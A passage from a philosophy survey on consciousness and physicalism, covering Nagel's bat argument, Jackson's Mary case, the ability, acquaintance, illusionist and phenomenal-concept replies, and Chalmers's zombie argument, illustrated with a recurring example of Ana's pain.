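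Nagel used "point of view" to mean a type, which many individuals can share. Cleo, who once burned her own arm, can take up Ana's. People can take up a point of view to a greater or lesser degree. Nagel mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and he allows that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He claims that we have to take up the bat's point of view, at least roughly, even to form a conception of its experience. Facts about what it is like to be a bat are therefore epistemically subjective but not first-personal.

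Nagel defends the claim that some facts are this far beyond our understanding. He asks us to consider intelligent Martians who can't imagine human experience, just as we can't imagine a bat's. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, and we know this because we know what it is like. We would make the same mistake if we denied that there is anything precise that it is like to be a bat.

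Physical facts are not tied to a point of view in this way. A Martian who could not see might never understand how lightning looks to us, but he could learn everything in our physics of lightning. Place and Smart had used lightning as a model for identifying sensations with brain processes. Nagel thought the model was useless for sensations, because physicists came to understand lightning by setting aside how it looks and treating the look as an effect on human observers. In a lecture that the Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024) have put online, he says that the physical world conceived in this way "contains no points of view", because we have moved all appearances into the mind. We cannot do the same when explaining the mind itself, since leaving our own point of view behind seems to take us further from the nature of pain.

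As an argument against physicalism, this can be set out in four steps:

1. What an experience is like for its subject is essential to it.
2. Only someone who can take up a sufficiently similar point of view can fully understand what an experience is like.
3. Creatures with very different points of view can fully understand the same physical facts.
4. Facts about what experiences are like are therefore not physical facts.

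Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, shows why the argument needs the first premise. Without it, experience might be like lightning, in that a Martian could fully understand what it is without understanding how it appears to us. The argument moves from who can understand a fact, in premises 2 and 3, to what kind of fact it is, in the conclusion. Van Gulick (2024), in *Consciousness, Subjective Facts, and Physicalism*, also points to this move from epistemology to metaphysics, and most of the dispute is about whether it is legitimate.

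A physicalist could also try to weaken premise 2. Sundström suggests that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. On his view, if we discovered everything that a bat's experiences represent, we would have all the material there is for understanding what it is like to be one. We still couldn't put ourselves in the bat's state of mind, but he thinks this matters no more than our inability to run like a leopard. This does not seem to help Ben much. He may already know that Ana's pain represents damage of a certain severity at a certain place on her forearm, but he still seems not to know how it feels.

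Sundström thinks that physicalists have no convincing account of why there is anything it is like to have an experience at all. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess remarkably well what is there. Their brains represent things in that region, but they apparently have no experience of seeing them, so representation alone does not seem to be enough for experience.

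Sundström also finds traces of a different argument in Nagel's paper, that nobody but Ana could observe her pain. He thinks this argument is easy to answer. If her pain is a brain state, Ben can observe it through his instruments, perhaps without realising that it is pain, just as someone can look at liquid iron without knowing it is iron.

### A pre-Socratic philosopher told that matter is energy

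Nagel did not draw the conclusion in step 4. In his 1974 paper, reprinted in Nagel (2024), *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, he calls it a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false. He thought that nobody yet understood how it could be true.

Nagel argued that knowing what "is" means is not enough to understand the claim that pain is a brain process. When we hear that one thing is another, we usually have some idea of how the two terms could refer to a single thing. He compared our situation to that of a pre-Socratic philosopher, one of the earliest Greek thinkers about nature, who was told that matter is energy. The statement would have been true, but the philosopher would have had no theory with which to understand how it could be true. Nagel thought that we are in the same position with pain and the brain. Knowing more about neurons does not by itself remove the difficulty, because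 we lack an idea of how a term for an experience and a term for a physical process could refer to the same thing.

We may have good evidence for something we don't understand. Suppose a man who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly when he opens it weeks later. If he knows that nobody else has opened the safe since, he has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, though he has no idea how that could be. Nagel thought that we might have evidence of this kind for physicalism. He cited the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that mental events must have physical descriptions if they have physical causes and effects.

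Nagel also suggested an answer to Kripke, who had asked why the identity of pain with a brain state seems contingent if it is necessary. We imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles pain. We imagine the absence of brain activity by putting ourselves into a state like the one we would be in if we saw no activity in the brain. Since these two acts of imagination are independent, we can always combine them, even if pain and the brain state could never occur apart. This would explain why we can seem to imagine pain without the brain state, but not why being in that brain state hurts.

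Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures unable to have them could understand. For example, someone might develop concepts for explaining to a person blind from birth what it is like to see, perhaps by describing the structure of visual experience. Nagel expected that such a description would always leave something out. Tümkaya reads the proposal as an attempt to make the truth of physicalism intelligible. That reading fits the 1974 paper fairly well but Nagel's later views less well. In the preface to the paper's 2024 reissue, Nagel counts himself among those who believe consciousness shows that the physical sciences describe nature incompletely.

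### The View from Nowhere

By 1986, when he published *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel was making a stronger claim about what exists. He held that we form a more objective view by stepping back and including our earlier view, and ourselves, in a larger picture that depends less on our own position. He thought that we can go a long way in this direction, even in describing minds, but that the picture will never contain everything. In his words, "reality is not just objective reality". The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that the subjectivity of consciousness must have as fundamental a place in our view of the world as matter or energy.

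The limitation applies to dualism too. In 1965 Nagel said that he could not learn from a description of a soul that the soul was his. In 1986 he added that it is as hard to see how an immaterial substance could have a point of view as how a brain could. A dualist who adds a soul to the objective picture adds one more object, and still has to explain why there is anything it is like to be that object.

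Nagel was drawn instead to the idea that the mental and the physical are two aspects of one thing. In an essay included in the 2024 reissue, he suggests that Ana's pain and its neural conditions may be inseparable aspects of a single state for which we do not yet have a concept. The felt pain would be this state from the inside, and the neural process the same state from the outside. But he admits that we would have good reason to believe this only if we needed consciousness, or something that entails it, to explain behaviour. He thinks property dualism is no less likely if physical causes alone explain the movement of Ana's arm equally well. This condition is demanding because the main argument for physicalism assumes that physical causes are enough.

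### Subjective facts, or subjective ways of grasping facts?

In *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of the 1986 book for the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams found it unclear what Nagel could mean by saying that part of reality is not objective. On Nagel's own account, objectivity is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist and others don't. McGinn's *Can There Be Subjective Facts?* develops this into a direct objection, arguing that only our conceptions of facts are subjective or objective, and that calling a fact itself subjective is a category mistake. We may be able to think about experience only from the inside, but the reason may lie in our own faculties, and other creatures might be able to understand colour experience fully without ever having had it.

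The objection is that Nagel's argument has to switch between two meanings of "fact" to contradict physicalism. If facts are whatever in the world makes beliefs true, Ben's neural description may pick out the same fact that Ana knows by being in pain. Nagel cannot assume that only people like Ana can understand that fact, because that is part of the dispute. If facts are what people learn, Cleo may well know one that Ben does not, but physicalists can accept that.

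A defender of Nagel can reply, following Kripke, that pain is a special case, because how Ana's pain feels to her is part of what the pain is. In Nagel's words, her point of view is "not merely a point of view on it". If Ben's description leaves out the feeling, it leaves out part of the pain.

This reply relies on premise 1, which a physicalist can accept. She can say that the feeling is essential to the pain and is also a physical property, which Ben's description picks out in other terms. Ben would then lack Ana's way of recognising the property, but his description would still include it. Nagel would reasonably ask how one property could be both a feeling and a pattern of neural activity. But this is his 1974 complaint that we do not understand how physicalism could be true, which does not prove that it is false.

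McGinn goes further than he needs to when he argues that if only creatures like bats could grasp facts about bat experience, reality itself would depend on a point of view. That does not follow, because a bat's experience could occur, and be exactly as it is, even if no other kind of creature could ever understand it. The equivocation objection therefore blocks the step from epistemically subjective facts to non-physical facts, but it does not show that there are no epistemically subjective facts. Van Gulick accepts that such facts exist and holds that they are physical.

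Another way to defend Nagel is to deny that subjectivity is primarily about knowledge. Lipman (2023) holds in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness* that some facts obtain only from a particular subject's standpoint, regardless of who can understand them. The equivocation objection does not refute this view, because Lipman does not infer what kind of fact something is from how people grasp it. But he needs another reason to believe that a fact can obtain from one standpoint and not from another.

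## Mary, and the replies on which she learns no new fact, 1982 to the present

Nagel thought that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson went further and concluded that it was false. In an interview with Garvey (2011), *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, he recalled that a psychology department had asked him for a lunchtime talk because he was one of the few dualists left. The talk became *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson 1982). Qualia are the features that make up what an experience is like, such as the hurtfulness of a pain or the taste of a lemon. Jackson argued that no amount of physical information includes them.

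### The scientist in the black-and-white room

Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths stimulate the retina, and how this leads, through the nervous system, to the throat movements that produce the words "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and concluded that there is more to know than the physical information she already had.

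Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument more exactly:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. There is something about other people that she does not yet know, since she learns it when she gets out.
3. There are therefore truths about other people that physicalism leaves out.

"Everything physical" includes a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, together with the causal roles of the states they describe.

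Jackson deliberately made the premises about other people. Before her release Mary has never seen red, so there are no facts about her own experience of red for her to miss. A physicalist can agree that there are new facts to know once her brain enters a new state. But other people were already seeing red, and Jackson thought that when Mary saw her first ripe tomato, she would realise that their experiences had always had a feature she knew nothing about.

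Jackson made the same point with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time because he sees two colours where the rest of us see one. We could know everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like. We would find out if surgeons gave us a visual system like his. But we still would not know what it is like to *be* Fred, or have the knowledge he expresses by saying "I am the one who sees the colour". Jackson thought that no information of any kind could give us that, and that dualists and physicalists should agree on this. His argument therefore concerns epistemically subjective facts, not first-personal ones. Ben would be in Mary's position if a new treatment let him feel pain for the first time, and he would learn something about Ana's pain without becoming Ana.

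### What books can teach

Mary could plausibly learn everything in the physics books from black-and-white television lectures, since learning physics doesn't require a colour screen. But Jackson's conclusion requires her to know every physical fact, which is not the same as knowing everything the books can teach. He connected the two in a footnote, saying that if physicalism is true, anyone who knows everything expressible in physical language knows everything.

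Some physicalists hold that everything could be physical even if the languages of the physical sciences can't express everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Owen Flanagan distinguished the claim that everything is physical from the claim that these languages can express everything, and thought that Mary's case might refute only the second. In 1998, Torin Alter made the related point that Jackson's argument needs the premise that people can learn every physical fact from descriptions, and that nobody had established it.

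So it matters what the story stipulates. If Mary has learned only what books can teach, she probably learns something when she sees red, but it might be a physical fact that no book could convey. If she knows every physical fact, by whatever means, it is not obvious that she learns anything, because what it is like to see red might be one of the facts she already knows.

Anyone who holds this view has to say what makes a fact physical when the physical sciences cannot express it. Moran suggested in 2023 that a fact is physical in a broad sense if it is wholly grounded in the facts of fundamental physics. What it is like to see red could then be a physical fact that Mary could not learn in her room.

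Other physicalists grant that Mary knew every fact before her release, and many say she gains only a new concept of something she already knew about. The philosopher David Papineau, speaking to the New Statesman, compared her to someone who knows who Cary Grant is and later discovers that he was born Archie Leach. A more radical reply is that she gains something other than knowledge of a fact.

### Skills instead of facts

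David Lewis, whose argument for the identity theory relied on the causal role of pain, thought qualia posed the most formidable challenge to his view. His *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread popular in Australia. Someone who has never tasted it does not know what it is like, and no lesson in physics or physiology will teach him. Lewis accepted this but denied that the first taste provides information. On his view, to gain information is to rule out possibilities that were open before. If tasting Vegemite ruled out a possibility that no physical lesson could, two possibilities would have to be physically alike and yet different, and a physicalist who accepted that would have conceded the argument.

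Lewis concluded that knowing what an experience is like is having certain abilities, as Laurence Nemirow had suggested in a 1980 review of Nagel's work. A person who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether he would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) described the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience. On this view, called the ability hypothesis, Mary learns something when she sees red in the same way that a person does when she first manages to swim.

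To show why a complete education might leave such a gap, Lewis described a machine with two parts. One part stores information and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to and uses the template to recognise that pattern again. An engineer could give this machine a full description of a new pattern, and it would still have no template, because nothing in it turns descriptions into templates. Exposure to the pattern would give it an ability but no information. Lewis thought people might work in a similar way.

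Lewis also argued that lessons about non-physical facts would not have helped Mary. Suppose that dualism is true, and that in addition to physics she studies a complete science of non-physical things and their laws. It seems just as clear that she would not know what it is like to see red. We find it obvious from the start that no lessons, whatever their subject, can teach her this. A dualist therefore has to believe in a kind of information that no lesson could convey. Lewis's simpler explanation was that knowing what it is like to see red is a skill of a sort that lessons do not impart.

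Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher, had raised a similar objection in 1985, imagining a dualist who lectured Mary on "ectoplasm". Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could plausibly tell Mary everything in the physicalist's story, but that a dualist need not think they could tell her everything about qualia. This is a fair defence of dualism, but a dualist who says that lectures cannot convey certain facts still has to explain why those facts could not be physical. He cannot do so just by pointing out that lectures do not convey them.

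### Can skills be all that Mary gains?

Jackson did not deny that Mary gains abilities, but he doubted that they are all she gains. He imagined that she had once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she goes back and forth, so she cannot be wondering about them. She seems to be wondering whether something is true of other people.

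Brian Loar objects that Mary, after her release, can reason that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suggests that she has acquired factual knowledge, because what she knows can be part of a conditional. Only something that could be true or false can follow "if", and an ability can't be true or false.

Lewis could answer that Mary's doubt about other people concerns a physical fact, namely whether they are in the state she is in now. If that state is a brain state, she could settle the matter by scanning her own brain and comparing the result with what she learned in the room. This answer protects physicalism, but in giving it Lewis would concede that Mary can now think about an old fact in a new way. That is more than an ability to recognise or imagine red, and it would bring him close to those who say that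 she gains a new concept.

Another objection is that a person can know what an experience is like without having the abilities. Earl Conee and Torin Alter imagine someone who cannot visualise colours. While she stares at something green, she surely knows what it is like to see green. A further objection is that a person can have the abilities without the knowledge. Conee imagines Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red, which she has seen. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she does so, she does not know what it is like to see it.

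Raymont's *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (1999) extends this to all of Lewis's abilities. A person can know what an experience is like the first time she has it, before she has anything to remember. Raymont also cites evidence that someone could recognise a type of visual experience without ever having had it. If a person can know what an experience is like while lacking one of the abilities, the knowledge cannot consist in having all of them. Michael Tye, a physicalist, accepted that none of the abilities is necessary. He proposed that someone knows what an experience is like if she either has Lewis's abilities or is currently attending to the experience and knows that it is like *this*. But knowing that it is like *this* is factual knowledge, so he had given up the claim that knowing what an experience is like consists only in having abilities.

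Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against the distinction the reply depends on. They held that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge: knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, tries to save Lewis's reply by separating knowing how from being able. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play. Similarly, Mary might know how to imagine red while still in her room, but become able to do it only when she has seen red. But then Lewis has to explain why gaining this ability counts as gaining knowledge.

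Stoljar answers that "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can mean either that she knows a fact that answers the question "What is it like to see red?" or that she knows a type of experience, much as "she loves what it is like to see red" means that she loves one. He thinks Lewis was mainly interested in the second kind of knowledge.

These objections make it hard to believe that knowing what red is like is the same as having Lewis's abilities, but they do not show that Mary learns a non-physical fact. Still, as Crane points out in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, a physicalist who follows Lewis has to show that Mary gains *only* abilities, and few apart from Lewis have tried.

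The ability hypothesis allows for first-person knowledge. Lewis held that pain typically causes a person to judge that she is in pain, so Ana knows that she is in pain, and Ben can know this fact too. On this view, Ana's knowledge of how pain feels is a set of skills that Ben lacks. His ignorance is real, but it is like that of someone who has never learned to ride a bicycle.

### Getting to know an experience

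Conee offered a different reply in 1994. Knowing a city by visiting it is different from knowing truths about it or being able to find one's way around. He held that a person is acquainted with something if she is familiar with it in the most direct way possible, and that the most direct way to apprehend a quality of experience is to have an experience with that quality. On his view the quality is physical, and Mary could know every truth about it in her room, including when other people's experiences have it. After her release she only becomes acquainted with it.

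The acquaintance reply avoids the counterexamples to the ability hypothesis. The woman who cannot visualise green is acquainted with it while she is looking at it, and Martha is not acquainted with cherry red. Tye later accepted this reply and gave up his earlier view.

"Acquaintance" is ambiguous, however. If being acquainted with red just means having an experience of red, nobody denies that Mary becomes acquainted with it, but the reply does not explain why she seems to gain *knowledge*. If acquaintance is a kind of knowledge, it may come with knowledge of facts. Alter argues that someone acquainted with a quality can then learn that an experience has it.

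Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna makes the problem clearer. Like Mary, Marianna grows up without seeing colours. She then moves to a place with abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but nothing whose colour would show her how ordinary things look. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which has the colour people see when they look at a clear sky. She is already acquainted with blue, but she may still answer wrongly. She learns the answer when she sees the sky.

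Conee can say that Marianna always knew which quality people's experiences of the sky have, since she could have named it in scientific terms. But she did not know that it was the quality she was now acquainted with. As with Mary's doubts about other minds, a physicalist would naturally say that Marianna comes to think of a familiar fact in a new way. Acquaintance may well make the new thought possible, but it does not seem to be all she gains.

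Brie Gertler adds that physicalists need to explain why having an experience should be the most direct way of knowing its quality. It is not enough for an identity theorist to answer that nothing stands between a person and a state of her own brain, because people are in many bodily states without being acquainted with them. For example, someone who has swallowed Howell's salt pill has blood in a certain condition and may not know it.

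If the acquaintance reply is right, Ana's first-person knowledge includes something that no book could give Ben, but it is not a truth he has missed. He knows about her pain the way someone with an excellent guidebook knows about a city he has never visited.

### Would Mary be surprised?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody can really imagine knowing everything physical about colour. He thought that we instead imagine someone who knows a great deal, and rightly conclude that she would be surprised. In his version of the story, in the 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Mary's captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She tells them at once that it is the wrong colour, because she knows in detail how blue and yellow objects would each affect her nervous system.

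In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. Dennett expected people to have this intuition and tried to explain it, so the result is not an objection to his view.

A better objection is that Dennett's banana story shows less than he needed. Mary might work out from her own reactions that the banana is blue and still be finding out for the first time what blue looks like. She could think, "So this is the colour people call blue", and this thought seems to be new. Dennett's defenders would have to show that she could have known how blue would look *before* she saw the banana. According to the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument*, Jackson's supporters also reply that we only need to understand what kind of knowledge Mary has, not imagine all of it.

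Stoljar argues that there may be physical facts of which we are ignorant, and that someone who knew them could deduce what it is like to see red. Tom McClelland turned this into a dilemma for Jackson's supporters. If they have reasons for thinking that a completed science would not allow the deduction, those reasons refute physicalism by themselves and the story of Mary is unnecessary. If they have no such reasons, we should not trust our intuition about her. The dilemma weakens the case against physicalism without requiring anyone to believe that Mary would be unsurprised.

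Dennett also proposed a method for studying what people say about their experience, called heterophenomenology. An investigator records a subject's reports and treats them as authoritative about how things seem to her, without assuming that the things she describes exist. Similarly, a reader can work out what is true in a novel's story without believing that its characters are real. The investigator then looks for whatever in her brain causes her to believe what she says.

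If Ana says that her pain throbs and has a quality no words can capture, Ben should accept that this is how it seems to her. He should then try to explain why it seems so, though his explanation need not mention anything that has such a quality. Place had already warned against treating reports as descriptions of objects on an inner screen, and Dennett turned this warning into a rule for gathering data. Under the rule, Ana has authority over how things seem to her, but not over what is going on in her. Critics object that the rule leaves out the most important datum, the pain itself, as opposed to what Ana believes about it.

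### Illusionism and the seeming that remains

In 2016 the British philosopher Keith Frankish developed Dennett's position into a general theory called illusionism. Illusionists accept that Ana is in pain but deny that her pain has the special felt quality she takes it to have. In *Conversation with Frank Jackson*, Sobrado (2025) summarises the view as the claim that people think there is something it is like to have experiences because they systematically misrepresent those experiences as having such qualities. An illusionist then has to explain how the brain produces the misrepresentation, but not how it produces the qualities. When Mary leaves her room, she starts to misrepresent her own visual states in a new way, so she seems to discover a new property that does not exist.

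Opponents of illusionism reply that an illusion is itself an experience. A straight stick can look bent in water because the stick is different from how it looks. But if it seems to Ana that something hurts, they argue, then something hurts. Kripke had made the same point against the identity theory. The philosopher Galen Strawson has dismissed illusionism as nonsense for this sort of reason.

Illusionists answer that their opponents read too much into the word "seems". On their view, Ana's pain seems to her to have an indescribable quality only in the sense that her brain represents it as having one, which inclines her to believe that it does. A brain state can represent a felt quality without having one, just as a belief in fairies can represent fairies without there being any. If this is right, there is no further inner appearance for the theory to explain.

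This answer is consistent, and merely insisting that the seeming is an experience does not refute it, since that is the point at issue. However, it is very hard to believe. People can easily imagine being wrong about what causes a pain or where it is, but it is much harder for them to imagine that they only represent themselves as hurting in the way they take themselves to hurt.

The exchange had not moved much further by January 2025, when Sobrado put the objection to Jackson, by then a physicalist. Sobrado said that there is still an experience on any theory, so the original problem remains. Jackson replied that we constantly describe experiences in terms that are not true of them. People tell a doctor that a pain is moving down their arm, but no one should think that the pain literally travels. When someone sees a ball coming towards her, her experience is not coming towards her. In such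 cases we describe how our experiences represent things as being. We go wrong when we mistake a property that an experience represents for one it has.

Jackson was happy to sound a bit like Dennett and Frankish, but he said that he does not deny that there is something it is like to see yellow, and he has a theory of what this consists in. He also said that the debate relies on people's beliefs and memories about experience. Since these are representational states, he thought such states had better be able to capture what experience is like. This does not quite follow, because a belief about a mountain is a representational state but the mountain is not. Sobrado was not persuaded by Jackson's theory and told him that the issue of sensation and experience remained.

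An illusionist can say that Ana knows she is in pain by being in pain, provided that "pain" means a state with a certain causal role. On this view she also knows how things seem to her, but she is mistaken in her conviction that the pain has a quality Ben could never learn about from his instruments. Of the replies on which Mary learns no new fact, illusionism takes the most away from first-person knowledge.

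### Why Jackson changed his mind

In 1982 Jackson was an epiphenomenalist about qualia, meaning he thought they had no physical effects. He knew this sounded odd, since the hurtfulness of pain seems to be part of why people cry out. He compared the case to a film in which a fist seems to knock back a head, though the projector produces both images. He suggested that a brain process could likewise cause both the hurtfulness and the cry.

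Jackson later told Garvey that he had come to see this defence as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense". If qualia had no physical effects, they did not cause him to write that physicalism leaves them out.

Jackson argued in *Postscript on Qualia* that Mary's change from not knowing to knowing what red is like has a complete physical explanation. Seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains her knowledge of what red is like when she is no longer looking at it. He held that our opinions should not go beyond what the best account of their causes requires. If purely physical causes produced Mary's new opinion about experience, she has no good reason to think it is about something non-physical.

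As a dualist, he had tried to meet this worry with an example about newspapers. A report in one paper can be good evidence that another paper carries a similar report, even though neither caused the other. He now thought the example failed, because we can infer the second report only if we know both papers were covering the same event, and we know this from the effects that newspapers have had on us. Our justification for the inference therefore still depends on the right kind of causes.

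This gave Jackson a reason to think that the knowledge argument goes wrong, but did not explain where. He found an explanation in representationalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents things as being. Finding out how things are related usually takes work. For example, a visitor to Chicago has to gather information from several sources to learn whether the weather is typical for the time of year. Jackson thought that seeing a colour provides this kind of relational information all at once, so it feels like learning about a simple inner nature. Since no simple physical nature fits the description, on his account we mistakenly conclude that Mary has discovered a non-physical one.

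When Garvey asked Jackson whether Mary learns anything, Jackson said that a physicalist has two options. Mary's new experience might represent objects as having properties that she already knew about under other names, such as similarities in how they reflect light. Or it might represent them as having a property that nothing has, in which case colour is an illusion. He joked that which option he favoured depended on the day of the week.

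Crane objects that appealing to illusion fails as a general reply, because a defender of the knowledge argument needs only one kind of experience and can choose pain instead of colour. Jackson would then have to say that pain is an illusion, which Crane finds barely credible. The reply that Mary already knew about the property is less exposed to this objection, and by 2025 Jackson was developing it in more detail. He told Sobrado that colours are locations in a space of similarities whose three dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Mary could calculate these locations in her room from the way surfaces reflect light, so when she leaves she only recognises them.

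Jackson compared this to the difference between being told "We have met before" and recognising a face, or between seeing in a mirror that one's knees are bent and feeling that they are. His position is now close to that of Lewis, whose reply he rejected in 1986. He also now believes that mental states are brain states that play the right functional role. On this view, first-person knowledge is a special way of finding out something that others can work out from the outside. Ana recognises at once how her experience represents her forearm, while Ben has to infer it from his data. Jackson admits that he is still drawn to his old view, and says that he sometimes has to remind himself of the case for the new one.

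Jackson's causal argument is powerful against the dualism he once defended, which held that the qualities Mary learns about have no physical effects. But it does not show that she learns nothing. If she learns about a physical state of the brain, that state can cause her new belief in the ordinary way, and his rule about causes gives her no reason to doubt the belief.

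## Two concepts of one fact: phenomenal concepts, 1990 to 2025

If seeing red is a physical state of the brain, Mary already knew about that state in her room. A physicalist who thinks she learns something when she leaves has to explain how that is possible. The usual explanation is that she gains a phenomenal concept, a concept of a kind of experience that one normally acquires by having that experience. She could already think about seeing red in neuroscientific terms. Now she can also think of it as *this*, and discover that *this* is what her books were describing.

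Stoljar named this reply the phenomenal concept strategy in 2005. Papineau says in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that most contemporary materialists accept it. Its supporters are a posteriori physicalists. They think nobody could deduce what pain is like from the physical facts, and they attribute this to how we think about experience rather than to what experience is.

### Why "pain" is not like "Hesperus"

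An astronomer who has not yet discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus can rationally doubt that what she knows about one is true of the other, because she cannot get from one concept to the other by reasoning. Mary's position seems similar. She has a neural concept and a phenomenal concept of one property, and cannot work out by reasoning alone that they are concepts of the same thing.

But the comparison brings back Black's objection to Smart. The astronomer picks out Venus by two different properties, so the way Mary's experience feels also seems to be a second property, and perhaps a non-physical one.

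Comparing pain with water raises a related difficulty. If the lakes and oceans had turned out to contain some other liquid, "water" would have referred to that liquid. But whatever Ben had found in Ana's brain, "pain" would still have referred to pain. Some opponents of physicalism think we need observation to discover a necessary identity only when at least one of the concepts is like "water" in that its reference depends on how the world turns out. If they are right, and pain is a brain state, we ought to be able to know this without observation.

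The physicalist therefore needs an unusual sort of concept. It must pick out a brain state without relying on any further property of that state, and it must leave the person who uses it unaware that the state is in her brain.

### Recognising an experience and using it

Brian Loar's "Phenomenal States" (1990, revised 1997) proposed that phenomenal concepts are a special kind of recognitional concept. In "Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap" (2006), David Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, explains the idea with a cactus. A hiker may learn to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its name or anything about its biology. If she later studies botany, she may acquire a theoretical concept of the same species and only afterwards find out that the species in her textbook is "one of those".

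The hiker recognises the cactus by one of its properties, the way it looks to her. Loar thought that phenomenal concepts work differently. Ana recognises her pain by how it feels, and the feeling is the very property she is thinking about, rather than a sign or effect of the pain. If that property is physical, she and Ben have different concepts of it, and we don't need a second property to explain how she picks it out.

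This answers Black's objection in principle, but mainly by describing what the physicalist needs. Chalmers complains that Loar assumed that experiences present themselves to us in this direct way, on the ground that dualists believe it too, without explaining how a neural state could do so. Papineau objects that if my concept of a species referred to whatever I recognised as belonging to it, I could never misidentify a bird.

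In a 2002 book, Papineau suggested that phenomenal concepts work rather like quotation marks. A writer can mention a word by putting it between quotation marks. Similarly, Ana would think "the experience: ..." and fill the gap with the pain she was having, or with an imagined version of it. Papineau later gave up this account because it requires Ana to have a general concept of experience already. She could not have formed that concept by comparing particular experiences, since she would need it to think about them. If she took it from everyday psychology, the concept would include the idea that experiences affect behaviour. Epiphenomenalism would then be a contradiction, but it does not seem to be one.

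His later account begins with perception. Suppose someone sees an unfamiliar bird in her garden. Her brain stores a template, which later sightings reactivate and she can also call up in imagination. What she thinks about when she uses it depends on the information she attaches to it. If she expects to find a claw missing next time, she is thinking about that particular bird. If she expects others like it to eat seeds, she is thinking about the species. If she attaches facts such as that what she is thinking about stops when she shuts her eyes and blurs when she is tired, she is thinking about her visual experience of the bird.

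On this account, a thought about an experience still uses the experience or an imagined version of it. The account also explains why Mary could not have had the concept in her room, because people acquire their templates from earlier stimulation and she had never seen anything that would give her one for red. Papineau regards this dependence on stimulation as an accident of human biology. If people were born with such templates, Mary could have imagined red in her room, and there would be no knowledge argument to answer.

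One objection is that Mary can correctly think, "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it". She could not do this if every thought about the experience had to contain it. Papineau replies that she can move the information she has collected into a file that does not use the template. She had to see red to make the file, but she can now use it without seeing or imagining red.

*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) ties the concept more closely to the experience. On this view, when Ana attends to her pain and thinks about how it feels, the pain is literally part of her thought, which is why the thought is about pain. A thought about water can involve any neurons that stand in the right causal relations to water. Ana's thoughts about yesterday's pain, or about Cleo's, depend on the concept she applies to her own present pain. Papineau, by contrast, thinks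 that a concept refers to an experience because its function is to collect information about that experience, and that some other mental symbol could have had the same function.

Both accounts offer an answer to the worry that two concepts need two properties. Ana's thought contains her pain itself, so she does not identify the pain by a description or by some feature it happens to have. This would also explain why "pain" could not have turned out to refer to anything else. Ana can still fail to know that her pain is a brain state, because a thought can contain a thing without describing what it is made of.

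### Why the identity seems false

Kripke had asked why, if pain is identical to a brain state, each seems able to exist without the other. Papineau thinks this misdescribes how the identity strikes us. People who believe that Cicero and Tully were two men think that Cicero wasn't Tully, not that he was but might not have been. According to Papineau, the claim that pain is a brain state likewise simply seems false to us, and it keeps seeming false even to people who accept it, including him.

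He explains this by how phenomenal concepts work. When Ana thinks that pain is a certain kind of neural activity, her thought about pain contains a pain, or a faint imagined one, but her thought about neural activity does not. It is therefore natural for her to conclude that the neural description leaves the pain out. It does leave the pain out in the sense that thinking about neurons does not hurt. But a thought can be about something without containing it, just as people can think about measles without having the disease.

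This could well be part of why physicalism is hard to believe. Papineau points out that, if he is right, the impression should arise only when people feel or imagine the experience they are thinking about, and he believes that this fits the facts. That is less clear, because someone can read about pain in comfort, without imagining any, and still find it hard to believe that pain is neural activity.

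### Zombies and Chalmers's master argument

Ana's zombie twin, an imagined physical duplicate of her, jerks her arm away from the hot plate, complains over the intercom and produces exactly the same scan, but she has no experience. Chalmers is well known for using zombies to argue against physicalism:

1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no consciousness.
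2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not necessitate the facts about consciousness, and physicalism is false.

A posteriori physicalists agree that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Phenomenal concepts would explain how zombies can be conceivable yet impossible. No reasoning connects Ana's concept of pain with Ben's neural concept, so we can apply his to an imagined creature and withhold hers without contradicting ourselves, even if both concepts refer to the same state.

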